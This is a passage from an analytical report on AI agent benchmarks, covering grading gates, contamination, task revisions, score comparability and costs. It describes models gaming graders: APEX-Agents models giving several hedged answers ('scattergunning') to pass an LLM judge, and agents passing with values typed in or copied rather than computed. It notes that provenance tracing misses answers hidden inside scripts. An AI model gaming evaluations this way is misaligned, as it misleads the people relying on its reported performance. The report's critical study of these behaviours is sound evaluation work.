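*AutomationBench* (2026), a benchmark of office workflows, goes further and gives no partial credit, because "Businesses do not want partially completed workflows." That argument justifies the collision gate well, since a toolpath that drives the cutter into a clamp is useless to the workshop. It is less convincing for a missing screenshot, which someone could supply in a minute.

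*Are Agents Ready to Teach?* (2026) uses a softer rule for teaching tasks such as writing an exam. High quality elsewhere can't make up for a missing essential part, but the agent still gets some credit for the non-critical parts it finishes. A rule like this would give developers more information about progress without making a full pass easier.

Sediqin and colleagues checked whether gates in Agents' Last Exam had denied credit to good work. They found 1,078 gates in the graders, about ten per task, and sorted them by whether they checked the deliverable, the required method or just the packaging. They then looked for runs that might have scored zero only because they broke packaging rules missing from the instructions, such as a required file name. Every candidate they found also had wrong values.

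This is good evidence that unstated packaging rules had little effect on these agents' results. It is weaker evidence about strict rules that the instructions do state, because Sediqin and colleagues counted those as essential. Their search would have excluded an agent that transcribed the music perfectly but left out the requested screenshot.

### Correct values, poor work

A deliverable can also pass every check and still be bad professional work. Hasanbeig and colleagues describe a user who asks for a column of totals in a sales workbook. One agent writes formulas that add up each row, and another calculates the totals elsewhere and pastes in the numbers. The two columns look identical, but if somebody later corrects a monthly figure, only the formulas update. The checker in SpreadsheetBench v2 compares values on 242 of the 259 tasks the researchers studied and formulas on only nine, so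 it would usually give the two columns the same score.

This gap is easy to close. A grader could change one of the monthly figures, recalculate the workbook and see whether the total changes. But somebody has to think of the test first, and comparing different attempts at a task can help. Other qualities are harder to specify. In *FrontierFinance*, human graders rarely disagreed about whether the numbers in a financial model were correct, but they did disagree about whether it was built so that other people could verify and maintain it. For legal work, *SoK* raises the possibility that judgment and persuasiveness can't be reduced to criteria written in advance.

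Graders that check only the result can also miss how the agent produced it. Sediqin and colleagues traced the values in deliverables that had passed back to the commands the agent had run and the files it had read. They flagged answers that the agent had typed in without any visible calculation, or had copied from the instructions when the task required it to compute them. They flagged one of the 22 passes they assessed from Claude Opus 5 and 10 of the 21 from GPT-5.6 Sol. A manual check confirmed all 10 of the GPT-5.6 Sol flags.

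A flag doesn't prove that the agent meant to cheat. The agent might have worked out the value in its own reasoning or remembered it from a public dataset.

Agents' Last Exam has some protection against unexplained results. In one sound design task, a judge must confirm from a screenshot that the agent worked on the project, with several tracks in place or controls moved from their starting positions. Tracing where values came from gives stronger evidence, and a benchmark can report that evidence next to the score without changing the grader. But if an agent writes an invented number into a script and runs the script, the number appears to come from a calculation, so tracing can miss it. When Sediqin and colleagues planted correct answers in this way, their method caught only 2 of 45.

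## How are the benchmarks kept current, and what does revision do to scores?

A benchmark starts to lose value once its tasks are public. One cause is contamination, in which test tasks or answers leak into a model's training data. The model can then recall an answer instead of working it out, so its score overstates how well it would handle new work. Contamination can happen by accident because developers train models on vast amounts of web text. Developers can also train a model for a particular test by collecting many similar tasks. The model may really get better at those tasks, but its score becomes a weaker guide to how well it does other work in the field.

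Tasks can also break, or turn out to have been broken from the start. A program that a task downloads may change, or the grading code may check for something the instructions didn't require. These faults usually lower scores, while contamination raises them, so an average can stay steady while both problems get worse. Agents also sometimes pass the grader without doing the work properly, which also raises scores.

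### Repairs to Terminal-Bench

Even a widely used benchmark can have many faults. Version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench (2026), the set of command-line tasks, came out in May 2026 and repaired 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0.

Nine tasks depended on material from the internet that had changed since the team built the benchmark. The team had stored a fixed software environment for each task, but that didn't help when a task fetched material during the test. Eight tasks allowed too few computing resources for at least one valid solution to finish reliably. Others had instructions that didn't match the grading code. In one, the instructions specified a PostgreSQL query, but the tests were written for Spark SQL, a different dialect, so an agent could fail by following the instructions.

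Most of the systems the team compared scored higher on version 2.1 because the old scores had been too low, not because the agents had improved. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 gained the most, at 12.1%. Agents also solved several tasks that none had solved before, leaving no unsolved tasks in version 2.1.

The repairs suggest that when every agent fails a task, benchmark teams should first check the task for faults, even though such a task can seem like the most valuable one in a benchmark because it leaves room for progress.

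Many of the fixes started with reports from users. Z.AI, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models, contributed to 11 of the 28. Such reports are useful, but a company has more reason to report faults that lower its models' scores than faults that raise them. Fixes based on these reports may therefore raise scores more than a neutral audit would.

Revisions don't always change scores much. Version 1.1 of DeepSWE (2026), a benchmark of 113 long software engineering tasks, updated dependencies, removed unreliable tests and began grading each agent's code in a clean environment. Overall pass rates and model rankings stayed close to those in version 1.

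### Hedged answers in APEX-Agents

In early July 2026, Mercor discovered that models were raising their scores on APEX-Agents by giving several answers where the files supported only one. *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) calls this scattergunning. It worked because the LLM judge checked only whether each required item appeared in the reply.

Suppose a task asks for a company's value, and an email shows that the bank always uses the median of comparable companies. A reply that gives two values, one based on the median and one on the mean, would pass because it contains the right number, even though a banker who submitted both would be leaving the decision to someone else.

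Some of the hedging was reasonable, because some original tasks left out information that an agent needed to choose an answer. Penalizing hedging is fair only if the task has one right answer and the agent can find it. Bennett and colleagues therefore revised the tasks as well as the grading, and removed or withheld the affected models' scores in the meantime.

Version 1.1, released in September, has 240 tasks, half the original number. Experts from the three professions audited the tasks three times, twice to check that each had a single, well-specified answer and then once to check that the information that decides the answer was somewhere the agent could reasonably be expected to look. That information is often in an email or an old spreadsheet, as it might be at work. The agent is told in its instructions that such context exists and that hedged answers get no credit.

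The team also chose a new judge, DeepSeek-v4-Flash, and used an automatic method to refine its instructions without retraining the model. Staff labeled 1,407 rubric items by hand for this work and set aside 354 of them for testing. The new judge gives zero for a hedged item but can still give credit for the rest of the reply. On the test items, it caught far more hedging but also wrongly rejected more correct items, with a false negative rate of 8.0% compared with 5.3% for the simple judge.

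That increase compounds across a task, because a full pass requires every item and tasks average about four items, according to Mercor's *APEX-Agents 1.1*, the data page for the new version. If the errors were independent, a perfect reply to a four-item task would pass about 72% of the time (0.92⁴), compared with about 80% (0.947⁴) under the simple judge. The errors probably cluster around unusual wording, so the real loss should be smaller. It still seems worth accepting, since the old grading rewarded a habit that makes agents less useful.

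Scores rose overall because the tasks were clearer, but the rankings shifted. Bennett and colleagues compared the new judge with the simple judge on the new tasks to isolate the new judge's effect. Some older models lost more than 20% under the new judge, despite the warning in their instructions, while most of the newest models lost nothing.

The total change in scores between versions is harder to interpret because the team changed the tasks and instructions along with the judge. After scanning 26,302 recorded runs, it also added software that agents had often tried to use. The revised tasks depend more on whether an agent looks for its employer's conventions. Gemini 3.8 Flash searched the messages in 93.1% of its runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 did so in only about 15%. A model could therefore fall in the ranking because it had relied on hedging, because it didn't search the messages,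 or both.

### Private tasks and rotation

A repaired task is still public, so models may have trained on it. Sun and colleagues try to limit this contamination in Agents' Last Exam by publishing only about 10% of the task instances and keeping the rest private. They plan to replace public tasks with private ones periodically, about every six months according to Snorkel AI.

Anyone can download the task descriptions and input files, but the reference outputs are restricted. On its data page, Berkeley RDI bans training on them and forbids approved users to share them or show them to an agent under test. It also logs who has access. These rules make the answers harder to copy, but a company could still download the inputs, pay its own experts to solve the tasks and train a model on the results. Mercor relies even more on trust. Anyone can download the APEX-Agents 1.1 tasks with the experts'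 answers after accepting conditions that forbid training on them.

Rotation also uses up tasks. If the team replaced 150 tasks every six months, the 1,017 finished private instances would last less than three and a half years. The usable supply is smaller, since the team can't publish many of these instances. New contributions could add to it. In July, Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026) announced a plan to expand the benchmark to 5,000 tasks by the end of 2026.

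To test whether the small public sample resembles the full pool, Sun and colleagues ran Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 on the full pool and compared its pass rates by domain with those on the public tasks. The correlation was 0.89, so the domains that were hard for this agent in the public sample were mostly hard in the full pool too.

But a correlation can be high even if one set of tasks is much easier than the other. The agent's pass rate was higher on the full pool in most domains, because the public set includes the entire Last-Exam tier and the private pool has a larger share of easier tasks. Sun and colleagues conclude that the public set faithfully reflects the difficulty of the full pool. It does show fairly well which domains are harder, at least for the one agent they tested, but its pass rate is too low to represent the full pool.

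This difference also makes contamination harder to detect. Normally, a much higher score on public tasks than on private ones suggests contamination. In Agents' Last Exam, an uncontaminated agent should do worse on the public tasks, so even equal scores could be a sign of it. The team could use Opus 4.7's results as a baseline and look for newer agents whose public scores have risen much more than their private ones.

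### Which tasks produce the official scores?

Sun and colleagues usually say there are 150 public tasks, but they report results on 152. Their difficulty tiers have 67, 55 and 38 tasks, which add up to 160 because the tiers overlap. Snorkel AI counts 147 on its archived page for v1. The scores fit a total of 152. For example, Claude Opus 5.5's pass rate of 38.2% equals 58 passes out of 152, and no whole number of passes out of 150 or 147 rounds to 38.2%. The other totals may come from different dates or different ways of counting tasks and instances.

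Version 1.1 has 122 public tasks. LLM Reference's *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a page that collects published scores, lists a result on those tasks from October 23 and notes that the official leaderboard showed v1.1 by October 26. The new version therefore appeared about four months after the benchmark's release, earlier than the planned six-month rotation.

The revision seems to have trimmed the old set, perhaps with some repairs or additions, rather than replaced it entirely. Six of the eight sample tasks that Snorkel AI lists for v1.1 were already in v1, including two from the Last-Exam tier (the circuit board layout and the parsing of a company's annual filing). Snorkel AI doesn't explain the change or list the removed tasks on its v1.1 page.

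Snorkel AI also says that held-out private tasks determine the official leaderboard, but the published scores appear to come from the public tasks. It describes v1.1 as an evaluation of 122 public tasks, and all 15 pass rates in its table match a whole number of passes out of 122. A random percentage with one decimal place would have only about a one in eight chance of matching. AI companies can also run the public tasks themselves. According to LLM Reference, Google DeepMind did this with its own harness.

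The private pool therefore protects future versions of the benchmark more than current scores. Developers have had access to the descriptions and inputs of the tasks used for the leaderboard, though that doesn't mean any score is contaminated.

### The same agents on v1 and v1.1

Several systems have results on both versions. The table below gives their full pass rates and mean scores from the two leaderboards, along with the "effort" setting, which controls how much a model reasons before it acts.

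| Model and harness | Effort, v1 → v1.1 | Full pass rate, v1 → v1.1 | Mean score, v1 → v1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Code | Max → Max | 38.2% → 43.4% | 63.2% → 71.6% |
| Kimi K3, Kimi Code | Max → Max | 28.3% → 35.2% | 51.6% → 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex | Not listed | 34.2% → 42.6% | 59.3% → 73.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | XHigh → Max | 30.6% → 30.3% | 53.6% → 48.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, Codex | Not listed → Off | 30.3% → 5.7% | 49.4% → 26.5% |

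Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3 are the best comparisons because their listed settings are the same on both leaderboards. Their pass rates rose by 5.2 and 6.9 percentage points, respectively. GPT-6 Astra's pass rate rose by 8.4 points. Neither leaderboard lists its effort setting, but it produced almost the same amount of text per task on both versions. Mean scores rose by between 8.4 and 13.8 points, which is probably too much to be luck, because mean scores within a difficulty tier typically had a standard deviation of one to three points when Sun and colleagues repeated runs.

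Removing hard tasks could explain much of the increase. GPT-6 Astra earned full credit on 52 tasks in each version, and Kimi K3 on 43. Their pass rates rose because the number of tasks fell from 152 to 122. If v1.1 is v1 with 30 tasks removed, and GPT-6 Astra did equally well on the remaining 122 both times, its mean score on the removed 30 would have been about 3%. This explanation fits Opus 5.5 less well, because it earned full credit on 58 tasks in v1 and 53 in v1.1.

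If the tasks removed from v1 were faulty, like the ones in Terminal-Bench, v1 understated the agents' ability and v1.1 is more accurate. If they were sound but difficult, v1.1 is just an easier test. The scores don't show which is the case, and neither would mean that the agents had improved.

GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't fit the pattern. Berkeley RDI lists its effort as XHigh on v1, and Snorkel AI lists it as Max on v1.1. More effort should help, if anything, but Sol's pass rate barely changed and its mean score fell by 5.2 points. A change in the harness or in the model OpenAI served might be responsible. GPT-5.6 Luna's result is easier to explain. Its v1.1 run had reasoning turned off, so the result doesn't show that v1.1 was much harder.

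Even setting labels can be unreliable. Snorkel AI lists one MiniMax M3.1 Flash result on v1 at High effort, while LLM Reference, which copied the same scores from the official leaderboard, gives the effort as Max.

Scores can also change a lot within one version. Sun and colleagues reported a pass rate of 15.8% for Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, but Snorkel AI lists 27.0% for the same combination on the archived v1 leaderboard. The 11.2-point difference is larger than any of the three increases between v1 and v1.1. The run's estimated cost also roughly doubled, which suggests that someone changed the settings or fixed a problem with the original run.

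### Keeping scores comparable

Revising a benchmark makes its scores more informative about today's agents but less useful for measuring progress since last year. Revision is usually still the better choice, because leaks and faults gradually change what scores on an unrevised test mean, even if they still look comparable, and a long series of misleading scores has little value. Teams can do a lot to keep scores comparable across revisions.

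The easiest step is to recalculate old results on only the tasks that both versions share. The Agents' Last Exam team already has a score for each agent on each v1 task, so it wouldn't need to rerun any agents. If GPT-6 Astra's pass rate on the shared v1 tasks were about 42%, removing tasks would account for nearly all of its apparent gain. When a team changes only a grader, it can also regrade saved deliverables, but it would first have to check that the old grader still gives the original scores. Sediqin and colleagues found that this was not always true for Agents' Last Exam.

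To compare agents over longer periods, a team can keep some anchor tasks, which stay the same in every version. If an agent released in 2027 beats a 2026 agent on the anchors, the difference can't come from new or easier tasks. The anchors should stay private, since they would otherwise be the most exposed tasks in the benchmark. They should also cover a range of difficulty, because a set that every good agent passes can't measure further progress. If the team finds a fault in an anchor, it should drop that task from both the old and new results.

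Teams can also run old models on the new version. Sun and colleagues report costs of $3 to $10 per task, so a run on all 122 tasks would cost roughly $370 to $1,220, which is affordable for a handful of systems. The team should include both weak and strong ones, because the score increases from v1 to v1.1 varied too much for one correction to fit every system.

An old model can be rerun only while it is still available in the same form. Snorkel AI warns that the variant of Claude Fable 5 that Anthropic served during testing may have been less capable than the full model, and that repeating the test doesn't guarantee access to the full model. Reruns also have to use the original agent software. Mercor publishes the software it used for APEX-Agents 1.1 and cautions that scores from a different revision of it may not be comparable.

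A public change log would make all of this easier to interpret, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) is a good model. In its April 14 entry, ARC Prize, which runs a benchmark based on games, announced that it would compare agents with the median human on each level instead of the second-best human. That change should raise an agent's score even if its play doesn't change. The entry also lists the old and new version codes of each game that changed. As a complementary approach, BenchFlow publishes an audited archive of the results it has kept for version 1.1 of SkillsBench, another agent benchmark.

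Scores are also comparable only if they use the same measure. LLM Reference shows an increase of 32.6 points on Agents' Last Exam between October 23 and November 18. The earlier figure, 43.2%, is Moonshot's result for Kimi K3.1 Pro. It is almost certainly a full pass rate, because the official leaderboard gives that model a pass rate of 43.4% and a mean score of 74.4%. The later figure, 75.8%, is a mean score from Google DeepMind. If both figures were mean scores, the increase would be about one point.

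## How much of Agents' Last Exam can agents complete?

By late November 2026, the best agent earned full credit on 47.5% of the public tasks in v1.1, or 58 of 122. The best rate in June was 24.0%. Agents improved a lot in those five months, but the two figures come from different sets of tasks. The current leaders' scores are also too close for their order to mean much.

### Results from June to November

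In June, Sun and colleagues got the 24.0% result from Codex with GPT-5.5. The same model came second, at 23.0%, in ALE-Claw, a simple harness that the team adapted from the personal assistant OpenClaw. Claude Code with Claude Fable 5 was third at 22.0%. The weakest of the 16 main combinations, Grok CLI with Grok 4.3, passed 6.6% of the tasks.

Published figures for the launch differ slightly. Snorkel AI announced a pass rate of 26% for the best agent, while the archived v1 leaderboard lists Codex with GPT-5.5 at 26.6%. A difference of two or three points between reports may therefore come from a rerun rather than a better agent.

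OpenAI featured the benchmark in its July release of GPT-5.6, and Berkeley RDI reported a pass rate of 30.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. Claude Opus 5.5 finished first on the archived v1 leaderboard with 38.2%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 34.2%. These results are the best evidence of progress because the systems attempted the same tasks as GPT-5.5. Opus 5.5 scored 11.6 percentage points above GPT-5.5's higher figure of 26.6%.

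Snorkel AI at first listed Gemini 4 Carbon in the lead on v1.1 with 45.9%, followed by Kimi K3.1 Pro and Opus 5.5 with 43.4% each. By late November, the newer models GPT-6.2 Astra (47.5%), Claude Fable 5.2 (46.9%) and Qwen 4 (46.7%) had passed them. Opus 5.5 scored 5.2 points higher on v1.1 than on v1, so the change of tasks probably accounts for more than half of the apparent rise from 38.2% to 47.5%.

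In its short list of leaders, Snorkel AI puts a double dagger after Fable 5.2 and a dagger after Qwen 4 without explaining either mark. Such marks usually indicate a difference in testing or reporting. Fable 5.2's score of 46.9% does look unusual, because 57 passes out of 122 tasks would be 46.7% and 58 would be 47.5%. The score could be an average over several runs or a result on fewer tasks, such as 53 passes out of 113. Qwen 4's score of 46.7% matches 57 passes out of 122, so it doesn't help explain the dagger.

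### Run conditions

Sun and colleagues found that only 3.8% of the runs in June reached the five-hour limit, ranging from 5.7% with OpenClaw to about 1% or less with the lightest harnesses. Those runs averaged 20.7%, compared with 33.2% for the others. The gap is partly because harder tasks take longer, but even within the easiest tier, runs that hit the limit scored about nine points lower. More time might have helped those runs, but there were too few of them to change the overall results much.

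Agents usually finish well before the time limit. On v1.1, Opus 5.5 averaged 87 minutes per task and Kimi K3.1 Pro averaged 30, although they had the same pass rate.

Once a model reasons at all, the effort setting seems to have only a modest effect on its score. According to LLM Reference, OpenAI tested GPT-6.1 Terra on v1 at five settings. Its mean score was 55.9% at the lowest and 60.0% at the highest, and it did slightly worse on High than on Medium. Turning reasoning off seems to matter more, since GPT-5.6 Luna scored only 5.7% on v1.1 without it.

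Sun and colleagues ran some combinations three times and others only once because of the cost. The leaderboards don't list the number of runs behind each result. GPT-5.6 Sol's 30.6% on v1 equals 46.5 passes out of 152, so it must be an average of at least two runs. The 15 results in Snorkel AI's v1.1 table all equal whole numbers of passes, so they look like single runs.

### How large a difference has to be

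With only 122 tasks, luck can easily move a score by several points. An agent may pass a task on one run and fail it on the next, and a different 122 tasks from the same fields might have suited the agent better or worse.

If the tasks were a random sample of a larger pool, the standard error of a pass rate *p* on *n* tasks would be:

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

For GPT-6.2 Astra, the standard error is √(0.475 × 0.525/122), or about 4.5 percentage points. A 95% range extends about two standard errors each way, so the model's 47.5% is compatible with a true rate of about 39% to 56%. The tasks aren't a random sample of professional work, so the uncertainty about such work in general is larger.

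Comparing two agents is somewhat easier because they attempt the same tasks. Only the tasks where one passes and the other fails help show which is better. If there were 20 such tasks and the agents were equally good, each task would be like a coin toss. A split at least as uneven as 14 to 6 would happen about 12% of the time, which is too often to rule out luck, while one at least as uneven as 15 to 5 would happen about 4% of the time. One agent would need to lead by ten tasks, or 8.2 points, to meet the usual 5% standard. If the agents differed on 30 tasks, it would need to lead by 12, or 9.8 points.

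The leaderboard gives only totals, so readers can't count the tasks on which two agents differed. A reasonable rule of thumb is to ignore gaps under about eight points unless someone has repeated the runs or compared the agents task by task.

By that rule, the order of the top ten systems on v1.1 is not reliable. GPT-6.2 Astra passed one more task than Qwen 4, six more than GPT-6 Astra and nine more than Gemini 4 Argon, which is in tenth place. But GPT-6.2 Astra's 15-task lead over Kimi K3 is probably real. With so many close competitors, the top system also probably had some good luck, so its score would probably fall a little in a rerun.

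Repeating the runs reduces only the effect of luck in individual runs. Even a hundred runs on the same 122 tasks would provide little evidence about whether an agent is unusually well suited to those tasks.

### When developers report the mean score

Google DeepMind's 75.8% on v1.1 is a mean score, so it isn't comparable with GPT-6.2 Astra's 47.5%. LLM Reference, in its November 18 entry, traces the 75.8% to a model card, a developer's own summary of a model's test results. Google DeepMind used its Antigravity command-line harness and the usual five-hour limit.

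LLM Reference doesn't name the model. It is probably Gemini 4 Neon, because *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced that model the same day.

Partial credit can raise a mean score well above the pass rate. Gemini 4 Carbon passed 56 of the 122 tasks (45.9%), but its mean score was 77.4% because it earned an average of about 58% of the credit on the other 66. Systems on the official leaderboard with mean scores between 73% and 78% have pass rates between 42.6% and 45.9%. If the model that scored 75.8% follows the same pattern, it completed about 54 tasks, which would put it among the leaders but not far ahead of them.

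Google DeepMind used to report pass rates on Agents' Last Exam. Its earlier model card *Gemini 3.7 Flash* gives that model's pass rate as 26.3%, and in October the company reported 39.5% for Gemini 4 Argon. A later comparison table from the company lists Argon at 69.0%, in a row labeled "Score". This figure is about 30 points higher because the company changed the measure.

The table is fair to competitors, since it also uses mean scores for GPT-6 Astra (73.1%) and Opus 5.5 (71.6%). But its numbers can mislead when someone copies them without their labels. LLM Reference ranks mean scores and pass rates in a single list. It puts GPT-6.1 Terra almost 17 points above Kimi K3.1 Pro by comparing OpenAI's mean score on v1 with Moonshot's pass rate on v1.1. On the official v1.1 leaderboard, Kimi K3.1 Pro is slightly ahead of GPT-6.1 Terra on both measures.

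OpenAI's July figure for GPT-5.6, 52.7%, was also well above any official pass rate at the time. Berkeley RDI avoided the problem by giving both the mean score and the pass rate for GPT-5.6 Sol. No official pass rate on the complete public set had exceeded 47.5% by late November, so if a developer gives only one figure from 2026 and it is 60% or 75%, it is almost certainly a mean score.

### The easier tiers

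Sun and colleagues divided the v1 tasks into three tiers so that teams with small budgets could run only part of the benchmark. The 67 Near-Term tasks are those that agents could already partly complete in June. The 55 Full-Spectrum tasks come from different subfields and are used to measure how well an agent does across many kinds of work. The Last-Exam tier contains the hardest tasks, and Opus 5.5 passed 15.8% of them.

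| Tier | Best pass rate in June | Opus 5.5's pass rate on v1 | Opus 5.5's mean score on v1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-Term | 38.1% | 53.7% | 83.9% |
| Full-Spectrum | 23.6% | 32.7% | 58.4% |

Even in the Near-Term tier, the easiest, the best agent on v1 failed to complete 31 of 67 tasks. It earned an average of about 65% of the credit on those 31 tasks, compared with about 38% on the Full-Spectrum tasks it failed. These averages may combine near misses with zeros, but they suggest that a typical failed attempt needs correction in the Near-Term tier and may need to be redone from scratch in the Full-Spectrum tier.

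The Full-Spectrum result is the better guide to how an agent would do on an unfamiliar kind of computer work, since the Near-Term tasks were chosen partly because agents did fairly well on them. But even the Full-Spectrum tier may be narrower than it sounds. Sun and colleagues say it covers all 55 subfields, whereas Berkeley RDI said in July that the benchmark's tasks covered 40.

### Differences between fields

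In the June data, agents did best in computational mathematics and in agriculture and the environment, with mean scores of roughly 55% to 85%. Business and law came next at about 50% to 55%. Education was lowest, below 25%. Sun and colleagues based this comparison on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, averaging each model's results over several harnesses.

The two models come from different companies but had similar strengths and weaknesses. Sun and colleagues suggest that models know more about some fields than others, and that developers train them to use tools mostly on work that resembles programming. This fits the high scores in computational mathematics. But it's also possible that the education tasks are harder or have stricter gates. The scores can't separate these explanations, because each field has its own tasks and graders.

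Some fields also have very few public tasks. Snorkel AI lists 19 tasks each in business and finance, computing and mathematics, and health and medicine on v1.1, but only two each in education and law and one in the social sciences. With two tasks, an agent's pass rate can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Sun and colleagues left transportation out of the June comparison, which used v1, because it had too little data. The results can support a claim that agents are better at computational work than at visual production, for example, but not one about how well they do at teaching or law.

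The small fields also barely affect the overall score. Seven of the 13 industry groups supply 110 of the 122 tasks, so an agent could fail every task in the other six and still pass 90% of the tasks.

### Changing the model or the harness

Sun and colleagues tested whether the model or the harness matters more by changing one and keeping the other fixed. In the OpenClaw harness, pass rates ranged from 4.3% with Grok 4.3 to 21.1% with GPT-5.5, a spread of 16.8 points. With GPT-5.5 as the model, pass rates across five harnesses ranged from 19.1% to 24.0%, a spread of 4.9 points. With Claude Opus 4.7, the largest gap among three harnesses was 7.2 points, between Cursor and Claude Code. Sun and colleagues conclude that the model matters about three times as much as the harness.

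That ratio depends heavily on the choice of models and harnesses. The models ranged from weak to strong, but the harnesses were all competitive products or closely related to them. Someone choosing an agent for difficult work would probably consider only the strongest models. The scores of the five best models in OpenClaw spanned 7.0 points, about the same as the scores of the different harnesses with Opus 4.7.

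The comparison also leaves out GPT-5.4, for which the harness mattered much more. It passed 20.5% of the tasks in OpenClaw, 11.8% in ALE-Claw and 7.2% in Codex. Something may have gone wrong in the Codex run, because its mean score on the hardest tier was exactly zero and the result doesn't appear on the archived leaderboard. Even without that run, the other two results differ by 8.7 points.

Some of these spreads could be luck. The 4.9 points between the best and worst harnesses for GPT-5.5 are a difference of only seven or eight tasks out of 152, and the gap between the highest and lowest of five results tends to be large even if all five harnesses are equally good. Newer results also suggest that the harness has little effect on some models. On v1.1, MiniMax M3.1 Flash passed the same number of tasks in Codex as in Claude Code.

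Replacing a weak model with a strong one is therefore the most reliable way to raise a score. If the model is already one of the best available, trying another harness may help as much as trying another model.

### Cost

More expensive agents aren't reliably better. In June, ALE-Claw with GPT-5.5 had the highest overall mean score, 45.8%, for $326 in model fees. Claude Code with Fable 5 scored 40.5% for $2,402, and Cursor with its own model, Composer 2.5, scored 38.5% for $87. Slower agents aren't reliably better either. ALE-Claw with GPT-5.5 took about 51 hours to run the whole set, while Claude Code with Opus 4.8 took 466 hours and scored 37.2%.

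The archived v1 leaderboard from Snorkel AI shows an even wider range. The last column below is the estimated cost of the full run divided by the number of tasks passed.

| Model and harness | Full pass rate | Estimated cost | Cost per full pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Code | 38.2% | $1,340 | $23.10 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex | 34.2% | $1,100 | $21.15 |
| GPT-6 Sol, Codex | 32.2% | $318 | $6.49 |
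| MiniMax M3.1 Flash, Claude Code | 29.6% | $91 | $2.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Code | 27.0% | $3,985 | $97.20 |
| Claude Fable 5, Claude Code | 25.7% | $4,340 | $111.28 |
| GPT-6 Luna, Codex | 25.0% | $21 | $0.55 |

Fable 5 had the most expensive run on the leaderboard but finished 17th. GPT-6 Luna passed only one fewer task, at about half a percent of the cost.

The cost of reaching a given score has also fallen quickly. In June, Codex with GPT-5.5 scored 24.0% in a run that cost $570. GPT-6 Luna has since scored slightly higher for $21, or about 14 cents per task. The highest scores are still fairly expensive. Opus 5.5 passed nine more tasks than GPT-6 Sol but cost $1,022 more. That is about $114 per additional pass, which is very little for a job that would take a specialist days.

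These figures cover only the model's fees, not software licenses, virtual machines or, most importantly, the time someone needs to check the results. The benchmark uses a hidden reference output to identify the correct deliverables for free, but an employer has no such reference and would have to check them all. For each correct deliverable, the employer would have to check four from GPT-6 Luna or about 2.6 from Opus 5.5. If checking costs more than about $16 per deliverable, Opus 5.5 is cheaper per correct result, even though its model fees are more than 60 times as high.

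## How does agents' work compare with that of paid professionals?

In Agents' Last Exam, a program usually checks how closely a deliverable matches an expert's result. In GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, people compare the deliverable with one made by a professional. Both of these benchmarks appeared in the fall of 2025, but their results differed widely. The best model equaled or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons on GDPval, while the best agent did so on 2.5% of projects in the Remote Labor Index.

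### GDPval's tasks

GDPval has 1,320 tasks, about 30 for each of its 44 occupations. The occupations come from nine sectors, including manufacturing, health care, finance, government and retail. Patwardhan and colleagues lacked the resources to collect tasks for every occupation, so they included only the highest-earning ones in each sector. This leaves out many smaller digital occupations.

The professionals who wrote the tasks had at least four years of experience in their occupation, and 14 on average. They had to pass a video interview, a background check and a quiz, and OpenAI turned away about nine in ten applicants. It paid those it chose at least $40 an hour.

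Each task consists of a request, any files needed to carry it out, and the deliverable the expert produced, usually a single file. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for the research group Epoch AI, describes some typical examples. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer prepares a quote in Excel from a price list and has to look up the relevant World Health Organization standards. In another, a supervisor at a private investigation firm combines two field reports into one report on an insurance claim.

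OpenAI has published 220 of the tasks, five per occupation, and bases its scores on them. Patwardhan and colleagues report that a task takes a professional seven hours on average, but half of the 220 tasks take five hours or less. The median task is worth about $175 at the occupation's usual wage.

### Blind comparison and the win-or-tie rate

The graders are other experts from the same occupation. A grader reads the request and its files, then ranks unlabeled deliverables from a model and a professional. Grading took 109 minutes on average the first time a grader saw a task. For the 2025 results, each model attempted each of the 220 tasks three times, and three experts graded every attempt, giving 1,980 verdicts per model.

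The graders could sometimes guess which deliverable came from a model, because Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the file names but did not edit the contents. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

The win-or-tie rate is the share of comparisons in which the grader judges the AI's deliverable better than the professional's or equally good. Because ties count toward the rate, a model that matched professionals would score above 50%. If the two were equally good and 14% of comparisons were ties, each would win 43% of the time, and the model's win-or-tie rate would be 57%. At that tie rate, a score of 47.6% is 9.4 percentage points below parity.

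Graders often disagreed. Patwardhan and colleagues count two identical verdicts as full agreement, a tie and a win as half, and opposite verdicts as none. By this measure, agreement between two experts was 71%, compared with roughly 50% for random guessing. One verdict is therefore weak evidence about a deliverable, but much of the noise should cancel out over 1,980 verdicts.

OpenAI also built an automatic grader, which agreed with the experts 66% of the time, about as often as the experts agreed with each other. But the grader runs on GPT-5, and it agreed with the experts less often on work by OpenAI's stronger models. Language models tend to rate their own output higher, so this is a serious weakness in a test that compares companies. OpenAI still recommends human experts for grading.

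### Scores since 2025

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, won or tied against professionals 13.7% of the time, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans*. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest rate in the first results, 47.6%. It did especially well on how documents and slides looked, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions. In government, retail and wholesale trade, the strongest models were already close to the professionals.

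By February 2026, according to Brand and Burnham, GPT-5.2 Pro had matched or beaten the professional in 74% of comparisons on these tasks. Graders preferred its work in 60% of comparisons, called a tie in 14% and preferred the professional's work in 26%.

GPT-5.2 on its highest effort setting scored almost the same, at 71%, but this combined wins in only 50% of comparisons with ties in 21%, so its lead over the professionals was smaller. Brand and Burnham still consider the combined rate more informative, because some tasks leave little room to improve on the professional's work. For example, one correct email about a retirement plan can't be much better than another.

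### Criticisms of GDPval

The most important criticism of GDPval, which also applies to Agents' Last Exam, is that the agent gets everything it needs in one clear request and never has to ask a question. Professionals in the relevant occupations rated 89% of GDPval's tasks as well specified.

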